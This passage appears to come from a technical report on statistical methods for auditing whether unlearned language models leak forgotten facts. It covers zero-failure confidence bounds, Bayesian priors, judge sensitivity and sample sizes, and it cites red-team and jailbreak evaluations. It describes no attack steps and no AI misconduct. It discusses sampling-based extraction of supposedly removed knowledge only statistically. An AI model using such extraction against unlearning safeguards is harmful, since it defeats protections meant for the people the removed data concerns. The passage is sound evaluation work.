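Other approximations avoid the collapse but give different answers. The Wilson interval, which many statisticians recommend for general use, has a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 2.7/*n* when there are no successes, or 1.33% for 200 attempts. But if the true rate were 1.33%, there would be a 6.8% chance that all 200 attempts would fail, so the data do not exclude that rate at the 5% level. The Agresti–Coull method, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures before applying the normal formula, gives 1.61%.

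*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that the rule of three is based on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. Some Bayesian methods do, depending on the prior. A tester who writes "3/*n*" has therefore chosen a particular method, even if the report doesn't name it.

The "mid-*p*" version of the Clopper–Pearson method is less cautious than the ordinary one because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. At zero recoveries, its two-sided 95% limit equals the ordinary one-sided 95% limit, because halving the probability cancels the halving of α. University of Helsinki course notes find the mid-*p* limit close to the rule of three, but point out that the rule of three is the only one-sided interval in their comparison. The match can mislead because it is between a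 two-sided limit and a one-sided one. A one-sided mid-*p* bound would be about 2.3/*n*.

### The bound applied to unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues describe their work as the first formal probabilistic framework for evaluating language models. Their "binary leakage bound" is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, computed separately for each question. It exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions they put to the *Who's Harry Potter?* model.

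The questions came from *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), a study of attacks on open models. The study used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers and checked for leaks by searching for keywords. With one answer per question, the ordinary Llama 2 model got 19 questions right (34.5%) and the unlearned model got 2 (3.6%). The 38% is therefore about 21 of the 55 questions.

A small sample produces a high upper bound even when every answer is clean, so a bound above 10% does not by itself show that a model leaks. Scholten and colleagues use 99% confidence, and at that level 43 clean answers still give a bound above 10%. But by default they sample 1,024 answers per question. With no leaks in 1,024 answers, the bound is 0.45%, and it takes about 80 leaks to push it above 10%. So the model must have given the keyword in roughly 8% or more of its answers to each of those 21 questions. With 100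 answers per question, four leaks would have pushed the bound above 10%.

The 38% figure is therefore evidence of leakage, not a product of small samples. It is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because some of the keywords may have been lucky guesses. The ordinary model answered only about a third of the questions correctly on a single try, so some of the clean questions with low bounds may be ones whose answers it never reliably knew.

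Scholten and colleagues also studied TOFU, measuring leakage by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. For one question, they drew 1,024 answers from models unlearned in different ways. Pairs of methods with identical greedy scores had clearly different spreads of sampled scores. Across the benchmark, negative preference optimization, a widely used method, had a mean overlap of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Their own method, which adds a penalty for varied answers to questions about the forget set, had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation that rounded to zero.

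Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that unlearning should preserve the variety of a model's answers while excluding sensitive ones, and that the overlap scores do not check whether an answer conveys the forgotten fact. These objections concern the unlearning method and the scorer, and the binomial calculation would work equally well with a better scorer. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to fixed inputs, so a bound of 0.45% for one question does not apply to a reworded version of it.

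They applied the same bound to three models that had not undergone unlearning, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Greedy answers generally suggested that the models were robust, but sampling showed that none was.

### Looser bounds for graded scores

The Clopper–Pearson limit needs yes-or-no outcomes. For overlap scores, Scholten and colleagues turn to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores is likely to be from the true one. To bound the probability that an answer scores above some threshold, they take the observed share of such answers and add a margin of

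√(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)).

Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of values within a fixed range, gives the same margin for the average score when scores run from 0 to 1. Neither inequality requires assumptions about the distribution's shape.

Both are expensive when nothing has leaked. For 1,024 clean answers the bounds are:

| Method | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.29% | 0.45% |
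| Hoeffding or DKW | 3.8% | 4.7% |

At 95% confidence the looser bound is 13 times higher. This ratio grows with more attempts, because the exact bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and the margin only in proportion to 1/√*n*. The margin shrinks more slowly because it has to cover the most variable case, in which half of the attempts succeed. The observed rate varies much less between tests when successes are very rare, but this simple form of Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this. Hoeffding also proved a sharper form that uses the observed average, and it gives exactly 1 − α^(1/*n*) when every attempt fails.

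A tester with graded scores can often avoid the problem by fixing a threshold in advance. Every score then becomes a yes or a no, and the Clopper–Pearson limit applies. DKW's wider margin is worth accepting when the tester wants bounds that hold for all thresholds at once, for example to choose one after seeing the scores. GS and colleagues sensibly use Clopper–Pearson for whether a test run failed and Hoeffding for the average reward. They also reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each run, so that the runs are independent.

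The choice of inequality becomes critical when the target failure probability is very low. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and that developers then show statistically that their system stays below it. Their method estimates a failure probability around each of many sampled inputs, averages the estimates and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Their example is a limit of 10⁻⁹, borrowed from aviation, at 99% confidence. They note that developers can use the inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance.

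Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests to establish a bound of 10⁻⁹, which would take 73 years at a billion tests per second. The exact zero-failure bound requires 500 million times fewer: 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure, which would take about five seconds at the same speed. Real systems run far more slowly, so most could not establish a bound of 10⁻⁹ even with the exact method.

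The example also compares quantities in different units. The aviation limit is a rate per hour of operation, while the statistical method estimates the chance that a random disturbance of an image causes an error. Comparing the two would require knowing how many such disturbances occur in an hour. Levy and Perl make clear that the method covers random disturbances and not deliberate attacks, which is a further obstacle to using it for an unlearned model.

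### Correcting for recoveries that the scorer missed

The bounds so far limit only the rate of recoveries that the scorer detects. Suppose the scorer detects a share *s* of real recoveries, and people have read all flagged answers and dismissed the false alarms. An attempt then produces a confirmed recovery with probability *sp*. The zero-recovery bound *U* applies to *sp*, so the bound on *p* is *U*/*s*. If the scorer detects 80% of recoveries, the bound for 200 answers with no confirmed recovery rises from 1.49% to 1.86%.

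Veterinarians make the same correction when they test a herd for a disease. Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, has an online calculator for tests that miss a known share of infected animals but never give false alarms, where a herd passes only if every result is negative. If an audit's scorer can give false alarms but flagged nothing, the auditor can ignore the false-alarm rate, because allowing for it would only lower the bound.

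*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to use the correction in reverse to convert an acceptable failure rate into an acceptable flag rate. With *s* = 0.8 and no false alarms, an auditor who wants to show that *p* is below 1% must show that the flag rate is below 0.8%.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate *s* from a set of answers that both people and the judge have labeled, and such sets are usually small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines such a small set with a much larger one that only the judge has labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a confidence interval has to reflect the uncertainty from both sets, and notes that most evaluations with a model judge report a single estimate with no interval.

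A simple way to do this is to split the 5% risk of error equally between two limits. Suppose the judge caught 80 of 100 known recoveries. The 97.5% lower limit for *s* is then 70.8%, and the 97.5% upper bound for 200 clean answers is 1.83%. The chance that at least one of these limits is wrong is at most 5%, so 1.83%/0.708, or 2.6%, is a valid 95% upper bound on *p*. If the judge had caught 16 of only 20 known recoveries, the estimate of *s* would still be 80%, but its lower limit would be 56% and the bound on *p* would be 3.2%.

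In *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, Green models the uncertain sensitivity with a Beta distribution based on earlier results and averages over it. If those results were 16 detections and 4 misses, a recovery rate of about 1.9% would leave a 5% chance of 200 clean answers. That is much closer to 1.86% than to the split's 3.2%, because averaging gives little weight to the possibility that the judge is very poor. The split guards against that possibility, so an auditor who has to convince a skeptic should prefer it.

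A clean audit contains no confirmed recoveries from which to estimate *s*, so the auditor has to get examples elsewhere, for instance from the original model or from human-written answers. These may be easier to detect than what an unlearned model would produce. A judge that recognizes every complete, fluent answer might miss a leak that appears as a hint, a misspelled name or a fragment surrounded by gibberish. If so, the measured *s* is too high and the corrected bound too low, and labeling more of the easy examples will not help. It would be better to include hard examples like these and to use the detection rate for the kind the judge detects least often.

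Improving the judge can also help more than sampling more answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a related analysis of tests for rare harms, assumes that the budget limits the size of the test and concludes that the test can assess some harms only with a more sensitive scorer.

### What a rate below the bound still allows

The 1.49% bound applies to a single answer, and it allows a much higher chance of a leak over many answers. By the definition of *U*, a model that leaks at exactly this rate has a 5% chance of giving 200 clean answers, so if the auditor sampled 200 more, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. In general, after *n* failures, the data do not rule out, at 95% confidence, a recovery rate at which *n* more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

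After *n* clean answers, the upper bound on the chance of at least one leak in *k* more is 1 − α^(*k*/*n*), at confidence 1 − α. After 200 clean answers, the bound at 95% confidence is 26% for 20 more answers and 78% for 100 more. Reisizadeh and colleagues criticize Scholten and colleagues for measuring leakage per answer without showing how it grows when a user keeps asking. When leaks are scored yes or no, this formula shows how the bound grows. A question with 1,024 clean answers has a bound of 0.45% per answer at 99% confidence, but the bound on the chance of at least one leak in 128 more answers is 44%.

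An attacker who can ask as often as the auditor did may therefore still succeed, even though the auditor found no leaks. The 3 in 3/*n* limits the expected number of leaks in the next *n* answers, and Tuyl and colleagues warn against reading it as a limit on the actual number, which can be higher. At a leak rate of 1.49%, 35% of further runs of 200 answers would contain four or more leaks.

These are worst cases among the rates consistent with the data. The true rate may be far below *U*, or zero, so forecasting what further attempts will find requires a prior over all the possible rates.

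## Beta posteriors and the choice of prior

The usual prior for the recovery rate *p* is a Beta distribution, the family also used to compute the Clopper–Pearson limit. A Beta(*a*, *b*) density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The density is flat when *a* = *b* = 1. Lowering *a* or raising *b* shifts probability toward *p* = 0.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each *p* by the probability of the data at that *p*. For *n* attempts without a recovery, that probability is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the product is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n* − 1). This is another Beta distribution:

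Beta(*a*, *b*) prior + *n* failed attempts → Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*) posterior.

Each failed attempt adds 1 to *b*, and each recovery would add 1 to *a*. Statisticians therefore often read *a* and *b* as counts of imaginary successes and failures from before the test. The calculation takes little compute. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), drawing from such posteriors for 100 prompts takes less than a second and needs no further calls to the model.

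### Default priors after 200 clean answers

Testers with no view about *p* usually set *a* equal to *b*. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), goes back to Bayes and Laplace. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), comes from a rule that gives consistent answers whatever scale is used for the rate. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), corresponds to no imaginary data. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓), which puts about half of the posterior probability on each side of the observed rate after at least one success and one failure.

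After 200 clean answers to one question, these priors give:

| Prior | Posterior | Chance that the next answer leaks | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 201) | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(0.5, 200.5) | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Kerman, Beta(⅓, ⅓) | Beta(0.33, 200.33) | 0.17% | 0.73% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none |

The Haldane prior fails because the density after the update is proportional to (1 − *p*)^199/*p*. Near zero, each tenfold decrease in *p*, such as from 0.001 to 0.0001, adds about the same area under this curve. The total area is therefore infinite, so no scaling can turn the curve into a probability distribution.

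The uniform bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/201), which is the confidence bound for 201 clean answers, so it almost matches the earlier figure of 1.49%. The Jeffreys bound does not have the same guarantee. If a model leaks in 0.96% of its answers, about 15% of testers will see 200 clean answers, and if they use the Jeffreys prior, they will all report a bound of 0.95%, which is below the true rate.

### Why more clean answers do not settle the matter

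Failed attempts change only *b*, so the influence of the prior does not fade as they accumulate, although in most problems it fades with more data. For large *n*, the 95% bound is about 3.0/*n* when *a* = 1 (the uniform prior), 1.9/*n* when *a* = ½ (the Jeffreys prior), 1.5/*n* when *a* = ⅓ and 0.6/*n* when *a* = 0.1. The Jeffreys bound is 36% below the uniform bound after both 200 and 80,000 failed attempts. One recovery in a long series would narrow the gap to 18%, and ten would narrow it to 4%.

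Kerman explains that a run of zeros contains no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any such evidence must come from the prior. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analysis cannot be called objective when standard "noninformative" priors disagree this much. They also find these priors unrealistic for rare events, because each is symmetric and so puts half its probability on rates above 50%.

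Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, defend the uniform prior. They object to values of *a* below 1, especially those near zero, because the prior then has too much influence on the result. In an extreme case, someone who starts from Beta(0.01, 0.01) and sees a single failed attempt ends up 93% sure that the recovery rate is below 0.1%, largely because of the prior.

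The Jeffreys prior is much milder, although it assigns a prior probability of 2% to rates below 0.1%, twenty times what the uniform prior assigns. Kerman replies that the uniform prior is not neutral either, because after one success in a long series it puts 74% of the posterior probability above the observed rate. For an audit, the uniform prior is still the better default, because its bound nearly equals the exact confidence bound, which a skeptic can check without accepting any prior. An auditor who prefers the Jeffreys prior should report both bounds.

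### Priors built from earlier evidence

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what is already known. For the contrast agent, they judged that the mean risk was 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and that there was a 95% chance the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times as high. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgments and is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 imaginary patients. After 167 real patients without a reaction, the chance of one in the next patient was 0.022%, and the 95% bound was 0.11%, as given earlier. They then kept the prior mean fixed and varied the size of the imaginary sample from 1 to 5,000. The bound never rose above 0.4%, well below the one from the rule of three.

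This way of fitting a prior can give more than one answer. In a similar example, Kerman found two quite different Beta distributions with the same mean and the same 95% point. The contrast agent example also has a second solution, at about Beta(0.22, 149), which gives a bound of 0.35% after 167 patients. An expert who stated only the two judgments would have no reason to prefer either distribution, yet one bound is three times the other. An auditor who uses an informative prior should therefore publish *a* and *b* and show how the bound changes under other priors that fit the same beliefs.

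For an unlearned model, the natural source of such a prior is earlier models that went through the same unlearning method and tests. Kerman would count earlier data as a smaller sample than they were, to allow for differences between trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that an unrepresentative prior can make an assessment "dangerously optimistic". That could easily happen if the earlier models were smaller or had less to forget.

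Winkler and colleagues give a second reason for preferring a full posterior to a cautious bound. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. To calculate the chance that she had the disorder, the family needed the test's false-positive rate, but the earlier results included no false positives.

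The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using this bound in Bayes' rule gives a little under a 2% chance that the baby had the disorder, while using the observed rate of zero gives 100%. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gave a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance of the disorder. The supposedly conservative bound had made the disorder seem about three times less likely, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

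An auditor could make the same mistake with a judge model. If the judge has cleared 13,000 harmless answers without a false alarm and then flags one answer from the unlearned model, using the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would make the flag look less serious than it is. The posterior mean is the right figure for the probability of a single event.

### Forecasting the next attempts

With a uniform prior, the chance that the next attempt fails after *n* failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. To forecast a longer run, one applies the rule repeatedly, adding a failure each time. For 200 more answers after 200 clean ones, the chance that all are clean is

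201/202 × 202/203 × … × 400/401 = 201/401.

Nearly all the factors cancel, so the chance of *m* more failures after *n* failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one leak in the next 200 answers is therefore 50%.

For any Beta prior, the chance that the next *m* attempts all fail is the average of (1 − *p*)^*m* over the posterior, which for large *n* is close to (*n*/(*n* + *m*))^*a*. With *n* = *m* = 200, the Jeffreys prior gives √½, or about 71%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 29%, compared with about 21% under Kerman's prior.

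These forecasts are much lower than the 95% in the previous section, which was the chance of a leak if *p* equaled the upper confidence bound. The forecasts average over all rates, and most of the posterior probability lies well below that bound. With the uniform prior, for example, half of it lies below 0.34%. The forecasts are the better guide to what will probably happen, but the 95% should be used to judge what the audit has failed to rule out.

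The chance of at least one leak in 200 more answers has to be averaged over the whole posterior, which gives 50%. Treating the posterior mean of 0.50% as the known rate would give 63%. The averaged chance is lower because the true rate may be well below the mean, in which case all 200 answers would probably be free of leaks.

The same method can also forecast the number of leaks in future answers. Tuyl and colleagues (2009) propose a "Rule of Four" for a second series as long as the first. With the uniform prior, the probability of at most three leaks in the next 200 answers is 94%, and the probability of at most four is 97%, so four is the smallest upper limit with at least 95% probability.

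### Allowing for a rate of zero

Under the uniform prior, the chance that every future attempt fails shrinks toward zero as the number of future attempts grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan's 1847 objection to this. If 100 cases have all turned out the same way and 1,000 remain, the uniform prior gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases turning out that way too. De Morgan thought this "at variance with all our notions", and suggested that people usually have other reasons for expecting a pattern to hold.

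A Beta distribution gives no probability to *p* = 0 exactly, so a tester who thinks recovery may be impossible has to put a separate lump of probability there. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea of giving a general law its own prior probability to three articles by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys between 1919 and 1923. In 1932 Haldane proposed a prior that combined a lump with a continuous density.

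Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that *p* = 0. If it is, 200 clean answers are certain. If it isn't, they have some average probability *L*, which depends on what the auditor expects of a model that does leak. The posterior probability of *p* = 0 is 1/(1 + *L*). The result depends heavily on that expectation:

| If *p* is not zero, it is | Chance of 200 clean answers (*L*) | Posterior probability that *p* = 0 | Chance of a leak in 200 more answers |
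|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, uniformly | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.25% |
| Beta(1, 100), with a mean of about 1% | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| Exactly 0.44% | 41% | 71% | 17% |
| Exactly 0.1% | 82% | 55% | 8% |

The first row's result looks impressive because the uniform alternative, though seemingly modest, assumes that a leaky model leaks in half of its answers on average. Such a model would almost never pass the test, so a pass is strong evidence that the model is not leaky. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call this kind of conservatism "deceptive" because a very pessimistic prior can produce an optimistic posterior.

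The last row is closer to what an auditor of an unlearned model should worry about. A model that leaks once in 1,000 answers would usually pass the test too, so passing does little to distinguish it from a model that never leaks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same point about harmful output. In its example, 520 prompts with no harmful output are 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

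The third row is the worst case for the forecast. If the alternative rate were much higher than 0.44%, the first 200 answers would probably have revealed it, and if it were much lower, the next 200 would probably be clean as well. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, for any given lump at zero, the most pessimistic forecast comes from a single alternative rate like this one, so an assessor needs to defend only the size of the lump. With even odds that the rate is zero and a future run as long as the past one, the chance of no failure is at least 83%. This lower bound falls to about 60% if the future run is ten times as long, and to the assessor's initial 50% if the run is unlimited.

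### What could justify the lump

Reliability engineers adopted this approach for systems that must work for a very long time. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a flight-critical program on 400 airliners, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, 3.6 million flights in all. Even a failure rate of one in ten million per flight, which testing could hardly demonstrate, gives only a 70% chance of no failure over that period. But if there is a 90% probability that the program has no dangerous faults, the chance of no failure is at least 90% however many flights there are. Unlearning in a popular chatbot faces the same problem, since users can ask far more questions than any auditor.

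Early failure-free use can also add to the evidence. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that confidence in new aircraft grows this way in practice. Regulators need enough evidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. A developer could release an unlearned model in stages on the same principle, but only if someone would notice a recovery. That is less likely than noticing a passenger jet's failure, because a user who extracts a forgotten fact may not tell anyone.

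The size of the lump needs separate evidence. Bertolino and Strigini accept a high probability of perfection for very simple, thoroughly checked programs, or where a formal proof excludes one specific kind of failure. They would also count the record of similar products, but note that the necessary statistics usually don't exist. Large language models are far from simple, and most unlearning methods have no such proof.

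A rate of exactly zero may not be possible. When software samples from a language model's full range of next words, every possible answer has a nonzero probability, and a model that never had the knowledge can still guess correctly. Strigini and Povyakalo address a similar problem with software by putting the lump of prior probability at a tiny rate instead of at zero. The arithmetic hardly changes as long as that rate is too small to matter over the number of attempts made. The lump then represents the possibility that this procedure almost never recovers the knowledge, which may be true even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

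### Taking the worst prior that fits

An assessor who cannot defend a whole prior may still be willing to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 99% sure that *p* is below *y*". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows what follows from such a statement alone. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the worst result.

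Bishop and colleagues asked when someone who is fairly confident of a strong reliability claim can safely treat a weaker one as true. They had in mind the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, and regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of the first figure could safely treat the second as true.

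Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − *x* that *p* is at most *y*, so that *x* is the assessor's doubt. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts probability 1 − *x* on *p* = *y* and probability *x* on *p* = 1. The chance that the next demand fails is then *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is never smaller than *x*. To bring that chance down to 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000.

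A few successful tests greatly improve the result, because they rule out a failure probability of 1. The worst-case prior still has two points, but the second moves to a failure rate low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the tests. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% sure that *p* is below 0.05%. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls from 1.05% before testing to 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure.

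Suppose the auditor of the unlearned model will say only that *p* is at most 0.1% with 90% probability. Before the test, the worst-case chance that the next answer leaks is 10.1%. After 200 clean answers it falls to 0.12%, and the worst case now puts the remaining 10% of the prior probability at a leak rate of about 0.6%. If the auditor is only 50% sure, the worst-case chance after the test is 0.24%. Both results are below the 0.50% from the uniform prior, because that prior gives much less than 50% probability to a rate of 0.1% or less.

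The drawback of this caution is that no number of clean answers can bring the 0.12% below 0.1%, because the worst prior puts no probability below the rate that the auditor named. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by putting some of the prior probability at zero. If 50 of the auditor's 90 percentage points are at *p* = 0, the result after 200 clean answers is 0.06%, and it keeps falling as the test goes on. The auditor then has to justify the probability placed at zero.

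Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is worst for one claim may be generous for another. The alternative rate of 0.44% in the table above gives the worst forecast for the next 200 answers. It also gives a 71% probability that *p* = 0, but an auditor would be wrong to quote that as a cautious figure, because an alternative rate of 0.1% gives 55%. As the alternative rate approaches zero, this probability falls back to the original 50%. Without a lower limit on how often a leaky model leaks, 200 clean answers therefore guarantee no increase in the probability that recovery is impossible.

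An assessor can also report the best case alongside the worst. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for language models by computing upper and lower limits on the posterior across a set of priors. A wide gap between these limits shows that the answer depends mostly on the prior.

Strigini and Povyakalo admit that pessimism can make a prediction too weak to be useful. It also makes the argument fragile, because a single failure reduces the probability of *p* = 0 to zero, and a pessimistic assessor must then assume a high failure rate. They consider this a strength, since engineers who see such a failure normally withdraw the product and look for the fault. An auditor who recovers an answer from an unlearned model would first have to check whether it was a lucky guess.

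Choosing the worst-case prior does not protect against a wrong model of the attempts. The calculations above assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from that assumption changed the conservative results significantly.

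## How many attempts a claim needs and when to stop

An auditor who is still planning a test needs the zero-failure formula in reverse, to find how many clean attempts would rule out a given recovery rate. Setting the probability of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to α and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln α / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Recovery rate to exclude | Clean attempts at 95% confidence | Clean attempts at 99% confidence |
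|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Excluding a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, quotes the first three 95% figures and requires evaluators to set the threshold from their risk tolerance before they test. If the upper bound is above the threshold, the claim is "unresolved", which the method never treats as safe. In the invented audit, a claim that fewer than 10% of fine-tuning runs succeed would be unresolved after 20 clean runs. The auditor would need nine more, each of which takes far more compute than sampling an answer.

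A test that allows no recoveries also rejects many good models. If the target is 1% and a model's true recovery rate is 0.1%, the model still has a 26% chance of at least one recovery in 299 attempts. An auditor who plans 473 attempts from the start and allows one recovery can exclude 1% with the same confidence, and will pass this model 92% of the time.

### Choosing the target rate

The target should depend on how many attempts people will make once the model is in use. Suppose they will make *N* attempts, and the developer accepts a probability *r* that at least one succeeds. The highest acceptable recovery rate is the one at which (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *r*. Putting this rate into the formula for *n* gives

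*n* = *N* × ln α / ln(1 − *r*).

At 95% confidence, the test must be 58 times as long as the expected use if *r* is 5%, 28 times if it is 10%, and 4.3 times if it is 50%. The 200 clean answers to one question in the invented audit would support a 5% limit for only three further answers.

Similarly, aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

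The multiple of 58 is high because it is based on the highest recovery rate that the test has not ruled out. If the requirement is instead a predicted 95% chance of no recovery in use, *n* has to be only about 19 times *N* under a uniform prior. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, prefer requirements stated as predictions. They warn that people who are 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1% tend to act as if it were 0.1%, although the remaining 1% of doubt could include much higher rates. In their example, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean, but only an 82% chance for the next 1,000. An auditor with no defensible prior should still use the larger multiple.

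### How often a leaky model passes

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* tabulates the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful output passes a test of *n* independent trials with no harmful output:

| True rate | *n* = 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
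| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur compares these sizes with eight public test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to exclude a rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1%. The comparison covers only size, since the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts, for instance, check whether a model refuses harmless requests. Like most of these suites, the invented audit, with its 400 questions, can exclude 1% but not 0.1%. A model that would leak on 0.1% of such questions has a 67% chance of passing.

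Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer who wants to say that a new unlearning method leaks half as often as the old one should therefore not rely on a test designed to show that it leaks less than 1% of the time.

### When no affordable test is informative

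The bottom rows of the table lead to a more general argument. Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 independent trials and compares two possible recovery rates for a model, one twice the other. A run with no recoveries at least halves the odds that the model has the higher rate only if that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 or more. At that threshold, a model with the higher rate passes 25% of the time and one with the lower rate passes 50% of the time. At much lower rates both usually pass, so the result barely distinguishes them. Kaur concludes that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

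A higher standard of evidence requires more clean trials. Kaur bases the standard on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the clean run has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from an alternative of 0.5% then takes 915 clean trials. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

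The argument is sound, but its numbers depend on the alternative and the budget. For an unlearned model, the natural alternative is a rate near zero, which is easier to distinguish from a leaky model's rate. Using that alternative halves the limit to about 0.7 in 100,000. The budget is harder to judge because a forget set may contain only a few hundred facts, so there may not be 100,000 independent questions to ask about it. Sampling 100,000 answers is easy, and the invented audit already has 80,000.

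Using a better attack can help even when running more trials would not. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If single prompts succeeded 0.1% of the time on unsafe models and 0.05% on safe ones, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to shift the odds as much. The percentages are invented, and an auditor would have to measure the actual rates on control models.

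### The precedent of ultra-reliable software

Software engineers encountered this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

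Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because testers tend to find common faults early and the ones that remain are rarer. Butler and Finelli described a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that rate of improvement continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

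Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. In the same way, 200 answers that don't reveal the knowledge give a 50% chance that the next 200 won't either. Claiming a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. They attribute this limit to a shortage of evidence, which they do not expect better statistical methods to overcome. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and then claims a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours must have been nearly that confident before the test.

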